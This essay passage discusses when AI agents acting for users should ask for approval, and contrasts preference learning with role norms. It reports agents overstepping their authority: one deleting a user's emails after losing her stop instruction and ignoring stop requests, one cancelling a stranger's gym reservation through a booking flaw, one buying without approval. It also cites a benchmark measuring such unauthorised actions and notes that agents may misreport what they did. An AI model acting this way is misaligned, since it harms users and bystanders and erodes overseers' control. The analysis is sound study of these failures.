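The off-switch argument helps people only if the switch works. Summer Yue, the Meta researcher whose agent deleted her emails, had told it "don't action until I tell you to". According to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), the agent had behaved well for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was much larger, and the instruction was apparently lost when the agent condensed the material to fit its working memory. She used her phone to tell it to stop, but it carried on until she ran to her computer.

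Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, measured how often agents exceed their authority. The researchers, mostly at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon, collected 44 documented cases of this and turned them into 286 tasks. For each task they specified the instruction, what would count as completing it, and which actions the user had not authorised. In one task, a user asks for help with a programming error and lets the agent consult a forum. The agent uses the user's account to post a reply that includes sensitive code.

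The researchers ran every task with four models, each at two levels of reasoning effort and in three software frameworks, for a total of 6,864 runs. Agents took an unauthorised action in 19.2 percent of them. The rate ranged from 10.5 percent for one configuration of GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6 percent for one configuration of GLM 5.3. The tasks reproduce situations in which agents had already gone wrong, so these rates don't apply to everyday errands. But the researchers counted only the violations they had specified in advance, so they may have missed others.

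Better performance didn't bring more restraint. Agents overstepped in 19.1 percent of the runs in which they completed the task, and more reasoning left the overall rate almost unchanged. In matched pairs of tasks, they overstepped more often under ordinary pressures (23.5 percent) than when someone had planted malicious instructions (17.6 percent). Defences against such attacks would therefore leave much of the problem in place.

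Agents consulted the user before finishing in 31.8 percent of runs. They overstepped in 14.0 percent of those runs and 21.6 percent of the rest. The difference remained after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for the model, framework, reasoning effort and type of task, but it doesn't prove that asking made agents overstep less. An agent that notices a boundary may be more likely both to ask and to stay within it. The study also tested consultation under ideal conditions, because the simulated user was always available, refused every unauthorised proposal and never tired of questions.

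### Advisers, coaches and delegates

Real people may want more control than is good for their results. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 243 people play three bargaining games in groups of three, trading coloured chips that were worth different amounts to each player. In one game, players could use an adviser that recommended a move, which they could accept or change. In another, a coach commented on a move they had drafted. In the third, a delegate made the move for them, and they couldn't veto it. All three assistants used the same model, and players could play any turn without help.

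When asked which they would use again, 44 percent of participants chose the adviser, 19 percent the delegate and 15 percent the coach, while 21 percent wanted none. Yet only the groups with delegates seemed to do better than people without AI. Their share of the greatest possible gain from trade was about 8 percentage points higher, compared with about 3 points for groups with coaches and less than 1 point for groups with advisers.

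The evidence for the delegate is weak. Its advantage had a *p*-value of 0.033, or 0.10 after correction for three comparisons. The baseline figures for people without AI came from an earlier experiment. Players had only 60 seconds to make a proposal, and the model used more than ten of them, which left people with an adviser or a coach little time to consider its suggestions.

Zhu and colleagues suggest that people lost some of the benefit by changing or ignoring good advice. Accepted offers that came from the adviser were worth more to the two traders together than offers people made themselves. But the researchers assigned each player's values for the chips, so nobody had to infer anyone's preferences. The experiment tests whether people should delegate to an agent that bargains well. If such an agent misread its principal's preferences, it would use that skill to pursue the wrong things.

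### Rules for approval

Developers have to turn this into rules for when an agent should stop and ask. Simple rules are based on what an action costs, whether it can be undone, or how confident the agent is.

| The agent asks when | What the rule catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The price is above a limit | Expensive purchases | Cheap actions that do harm, such as removing a stranger from a gym's waiting list |
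| Nobody can undo the action | Deleted files and nonrefundable tickets | Reversible mistakes that the user never notices |
| Its confidence is low | Unfamiliar choices | Confident mistakes |
| The answer is worth more than the interruption | Choices where doubt and stakes are both high | Anything the agent wrongly rules out |

Reversibility can matter more than price. Suppose the traveller could exchange the faster flight for the cheaper one for a $30 fee. If the agent bought the faster flight without asking and she exchanged it whenever it didn't suit her, she would gain 0.50 × 400 − 0.50 × 30 = $185 on average. Asking first would add only $15, compared with the $121 it adds when the ticket is nonrefundable. This assumes she notices the purchase before the exchange period ends.

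Instead of asking, an agent can announce what it is about to do and go ahead unless the user objects in time. Zhu and colleagues call this a veto window. The user doesn't have to reply if she agrees, but the agent treats her silence as consent when she may not have seen the announcement. A veto window is therefore better suited to actions that are easy to undo, such as booking a restaurant table with free cancellation, than to actions like deleting an inbox.

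Frequent questions also make each question less useful, because people start approving requests without reading them. If the traveller approves a share *r* of requests unread and decides correctly on the rest, asking about the nonrefundable flight is worth (1 − *r*) × $121, or about $30 when three requests in four go unread. An agent that asks about every taxi and sandwich therefore weakens the check on the flight, and it should take this into account when deciding whether to ask. It can ask less often by grouping small questions together or by getting permission for a whole class of actions, such as booking any refundable hotel under $150 a night.

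A rule based on the value of asking makes the best use of the user's attention if the agent's beliefs are sound, but it fails when the agent is confidently wrong. Fixed limits on expensive and irreversible actions cover that case if something other than the agent enforces them. If Yue's email account had let the agent read messages but not delete them, it wouldn't have mattered that the agent lost her instruction. The limits must also cover every way to get the same result. Benning's agent normally sent her a link to approve any credit card purchase, but it bought her a bikini without approval because she had store credit.

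## From one person's wishes to value learning

An agent that books flights for one traveller needs to learn only a small part of what she values, but researchers in value learning often want agents to learn much more. Paul Christiano described the two extremes in Arbital's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*.

*Narrow value learning* means learning what someone wants in the task at hand, including her smaller goals and what she values as a means to them. In Christiano's example, the system learns that its user is trying to schedule an appointment. *Ambitious value learning* means learning what would be good by human standards in any situation, including ones nobody has faced. A system that had learned this could go on pursuing a person's goals after her death or, if humanity disappeared, rebuild the kind of civilisation people would want. It might also spend months on projects its user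 would never have chosen, because it judged that they served her real goals better.

A narrow learner has to learn that the traveller wants to reach Washington before her meeting and values an hour of her time at about $40. An ambitious one would also have to learn whether her job is worth the time away from her child, and how much her convenience should count compared with the interests of people not yet born.

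Christiano considers the ambitious version far harder, because people are unsure about such questions and answer even simple ones inconsistently. Where a person's preferences conflict or give no answer, a narrow learner can aim just to do as well as a human assistant would, and to make only improvements that people would reliably recognise as improvements. He acknowledges that this might not be enough, because a very capable system could make plans that no human assistant would have thought of.

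### What a personal agent might skip

A narrow learner seems to avoid much of what makes value learning hard. It serves one person, so it doesn't have to combine the wishes of people who disagree. It can ask her what she wants now, so it doesn't have to work out what she would want if she had full information and reflected ideally. And its new choices are similar to the ones it learned from, since next month's flight will probably resemble last month's.

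In April 2026, Andrew Bird of Melbourne was using an OpenClaw agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to book popular gym classes. During this seemingly low-risk task, the agent reportedly removed another customer from a waiting list. In *When my AI agent hacked my gym, Mythos stopped feeling theoretical*, Bird wrote that it could book classes months before the gym released them and could cancel other members' reservations. He didn't write that it had cancelled any, and he later deleted the post.

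ABC News in Australia reported the rest of the story in August. According to SigmaLive's *AI agent hacks gym to secure pilates class spot*, which reprints a BBC article, Bird had wondered whether the agent could move him up a waiting list. The agent replied that the booking software didn't check who was cancelling a reservation. It had tested this by cancelling the reservation of the person at the top of the list, which moved Bird from fourth place to third. He asked the agent to undo the cancellation, but it couldn't, so he had it report the flaw. Bird says he never intended to take anyone's place.

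The evidence quoted for the removal is the agent's own message, and agents sometimes misreport what they have done. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1642* lists the removal as reported rather than established. It is also unclear how far Bird had asked the agent to act. In Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI agent tasked with booking a gym class hacks system*, he asks whether there is a way to move up. The agent could have answered by describing the flaw without using it.

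The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the government's cyber-security agency, advises individuals to give agents only low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Most people would have put a Pilates booking in that category, but the agent was skilled enough to go far beyond anything Bird had done before. The gym's website presumably doesn't let customers cancel a stranger's reservation, so Bird had never had the chance to refuse to do it. The more ways an agent can find to do an errand, the more often it will face options its principal has never considered.

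### What Bird's bookings could show

Bird had a *preference about means*, a preference over how a result comes about. He would have liked to move up the list by waiting, but he would rather have stayed fourth than move up by removing someone. An agent can represent this by treating the two ways of moving up as different outcomes. It then needs to know how strongly he objects to removing someone.

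Let *k* be the number of dollars Bird would give up to avoid taking someone's place by a trick. His past bookings never offered him that option, so they are equally likely whatever *k* is. The probability of the record given *k* therefore equals its overall probability, and Bayes' rule reduces to

P(*k* | record) = P(*k*).

A thousand more bookings would leave the agent's belief exactly where it started.

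Bird's feedback might even have misled the agent. It told him about the early bookings before the waiting-list request, and neither his post nor the BBC's account mentions an objection. An agent that took his silence as approval would have lowered its estimate of *k* just before that request.

The agent's belief about *k* must come from knowledge of people in general. A language model has been trained on a great deal of text about queues and fairness, and this one may have known it was doing something wrong. Tom's Hardware reports that it apologised and said it should have been more careful, but this is weak evidence because chatbots readily apologise when someone complains. If the model did know the norm, the agent needed to consult that knowledge before acting, like the models in Xu and colleagues' simulated household, and knowing more about Bird would not have helped.

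If Bird hadn't cared about the stranger, *k* would have been zero, and an agent that knew him perfectly would have removed her, even though she was entitled to her place. So the agent also needed to know what it owed to people it wasn't acting for, and it couldn't have learned that from a record of Bird's tastes.

### The case for learning preferences

Stuart Russell, who helped develop inverse reinforcement learning and assistance games, sees such incidents as the result of systems pursuing objectives too well. Agents are "increasingly capable of pursuing those objectives", he says in an interview quoted in Tuquero's *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* (2026), and the harm grows with their capability. In his book *Human Compatible* (2019), he proposes machines whose only aim is to satisfy human preferences. These machines start out uncertain what those preferences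 are and learn about them from human behaviour.

The argument rests on three premises. People's preferences cover everything they care about, including how things get done and what happens to others. Human behaviour, including what people write and how they react, contains evidence of those preferences. A machine that accounts for its own uncertainty has a reason to be careful. If all three hold, the gym case was a failure to learn preferences, or to account for uncertainty about them, and it gives no reason to aim at something other than preferences.

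The conclusion depends heavily on the third premise. Suppose moving up one place was worth $10 to Bird, and the agent thought there was a one in ten chance that *k* was $200 and a nine in ten chance that it was zero. Removing the stranger would then have been worth $10 − 0.1 × $200 = −$10 to him on average. The agent should have left her alone or asked Bird, even though it thought he probably wouldn't mind her removal.

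This doesn't help with a principal who really doesn't mind. Russell argues that machines should give weight to everyone's preferences, because a machine loyal only to its owner would harm other people on the owner's behalf. That would protect many strangers, but it brings back the problem of combining different people's wishes, which a personal agent was supposed to avoid.

Weighing both people's preferences equally can also give the wrong answer. If the place is worth $10 to the principal and $5 to the stranger, the agent will remove the stranger, for a net gain of $5. Most people would say that the place is the stranger's because she joined the list earlier, however little she wants it.

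A defender of preferences can reply that the sum leaves people out. Members benefit from a waiting list they can rely on, and if a hundred of them would each pay a dollar to keep agents from tampering with it, the removal does far more harm than good. The wider effects could also be large. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) predicts that billions of agents will multiply the consequences of every loophole they learn to exploit. The reply is plausible, but an agent can hardly estimate the wishes of everyone affected each time it books a class. It would do better to follow the gym's existing rule for who gets a place when several members want it. Someone who thinks only preferences ultimately matter can accept this and treat the rule as a practical shortcut.

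### The case for following norms

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that such rules are more than a shortcut. It proposes that AI systems should follow *role norms*, the standards appropriate to a social role such as general-purpose assistant, and that the people affected should negotiate and agree on these standards.

They argue that people form preferences from reasons and values, so an agent that learns only the preferences misses what produced them. They also argue that some values have no common scale. Bird may have no exchange rate between a Pilates class and fairness, in which case there is no true value of *k* for the agent to find. Preferences also change over time and vary with context, so it is unclear what serving them over time means. Finally, expected utility theory tests whether preferences are consistent, not whether they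 are acceptable, so a man who consistently enjoys pushing in front of strangers meets its requirements.

If these premises are right, an agent needs some standard besides its principal's preferences. By the standard Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose, Bird's agent went wrong because a good assistant doesn't cancel a stranger's reservation, even if its principal would like it to.

One response to the news that fits this view appears in TechRadar's *I thought asking an AI agent to book a gym class was*, whose writer decided to add a sentence to every prompt. The sentence tells the agent to use only the options open to an ordinary user, not to get around restrictions or alter anyone else's booking, and to ask before doing anything irreversible. Anyone could use it, because it doesn't mention the writer's own tastes. But he wrote it after reading what had gone wrong, and it may not cover a different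 workaround by another agent.

Much of what developers call preference learning may already be norm learning. When contractors chose the better of two clips of a robot attempting a backflip, they were applying a standard for a good backflip, whether or not they wanted to see one. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) adopts this interpretation from Zhi-Xuan and colleagues. It adds that training fixes the standard as it was when developers collected the judgements, while people and their circumstances keep changing. The norms an agent has learned can therefore become outdated, as its learned preferences can.

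Role norms don't determine which flight an agent should buy. A good assistant buys the flight that suits the traveller, so it has to estimate *w*. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept reward learning in narrow tasks where people are willing to trade their values against each other, as they usually are with money and hours. The two sides can therefore agree about flights A and B, and about most of what an agent does in a day.

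It is harder to say who decides the norms. Agents that compare fares affect airlines, which might agree only to a norm that discourages comparison. Members of the same gym might disagree about whether booking months early is cheating. An agent that inferred norms from behaviour would also still face the problem that the same behaviour fits many explanations. For example, people may keep to a queue because they believe in fairness or only because they fear a scene.

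People state, teach and enforce norms in public, which makes them easier to learn than private preferences. An agent can learn about queues from millions of people and from the gym's own terms, but only Bird could tell it what Bird wants. This advantage is smaller for questions about what AI agents may do, because society has had little time to settle them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say they are setting out a research agenda and don't claim to have a decisive argument for any one thesis.

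The two approaches lead to the same behaviour when the principal is considerate, but they differ when an agent gathers evidence that its principal likes to jump queues. An agent that serves only his preferences becomes more willing to remove someone from the list with each new piece of evidence. An agent that weighs everyone's preferences may still remove a stranger if the principal wants the place much more than the stranger does. An agent that follows role norms keeps to the list in both cases, though it may miss the rare emergency in which jumping the queue is justified.

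### What success with errands would show

Personal agents may become very good at serving their principals. Whether that would bring ambitious value learning any closer is disputed.

In *Ambitious vs narrow value learning*, Christiano concludes that effective narrow learning would make even superintelligent AI significantly easier to control. He argues that people have some fairly clear goals, such as staying in control of the AI systems they use and better understanding what they want, though these goals are far from a complete account of what is good. A narrow learner could pursue them with all its ability. It could also correct errors in people's thinking as they deliberate, and people could then define what is valuable as whatever they would judge valuable after long deliberation of this kind.

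Errands also test whether agents can apply what they know about people in unfamiliar situations, which is otherwise hard to test. An agent on an ordinary errand can discover options that nobody foresaw, as in the waiting list case. If agents regularly handled such discoveries well, that would be some evidence of this ability.

There are several reasons to doubt that evidence from everyday tasks would carry over to value learning. A traveller can reject a bad flight, but nobody could correct a system that was rebuilding civilisation. Agents can also do well on errands by guessing what most people want, but that fails on questions where people disagree or have no view. The plan to rely on deliberation assumes that people deliberate well. They may do so partly because they can't act on each conclusion the moment they reach it, and a powerful assistant would remove that delay.

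The errands people delegate are also a favourable sample of how agents behave. The Indian Express cites research suggesting that people are more willing to adopt agents with moderate autonomy than highly autonomous ones. If so, agents would earn most of their good record under supervision, and that record would be weak evidence of how they behave unsupervised.

A rough calculation combines these considerations. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20 percent chance that present methods could be extended to ambitious value learning. She thinks personal agents built with these methods would succeed 95 percent of the time if the methods could be extended, and 70 percent of the time if they couldn't, because errands are easier. Seeing the agents succeed should raise her estimate from 20 percent to only about 25 percent, while seeing them fail should lower it to 4 percent. The numbers are invented,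 but failure should shift her estimate more than success whenever the agents are likely to succeed at errands either way.

The calculation treats success as a single thing, although an agent can succeed at one part of an errand and fail at another. An agent that always found the flight its principal wanted would show that it can learn her tastes. To provide evidence about the ambitious problem, it would also have to find shortcuts that would harm a stranger and decline to take them, even though its principal wouldn't have minded.
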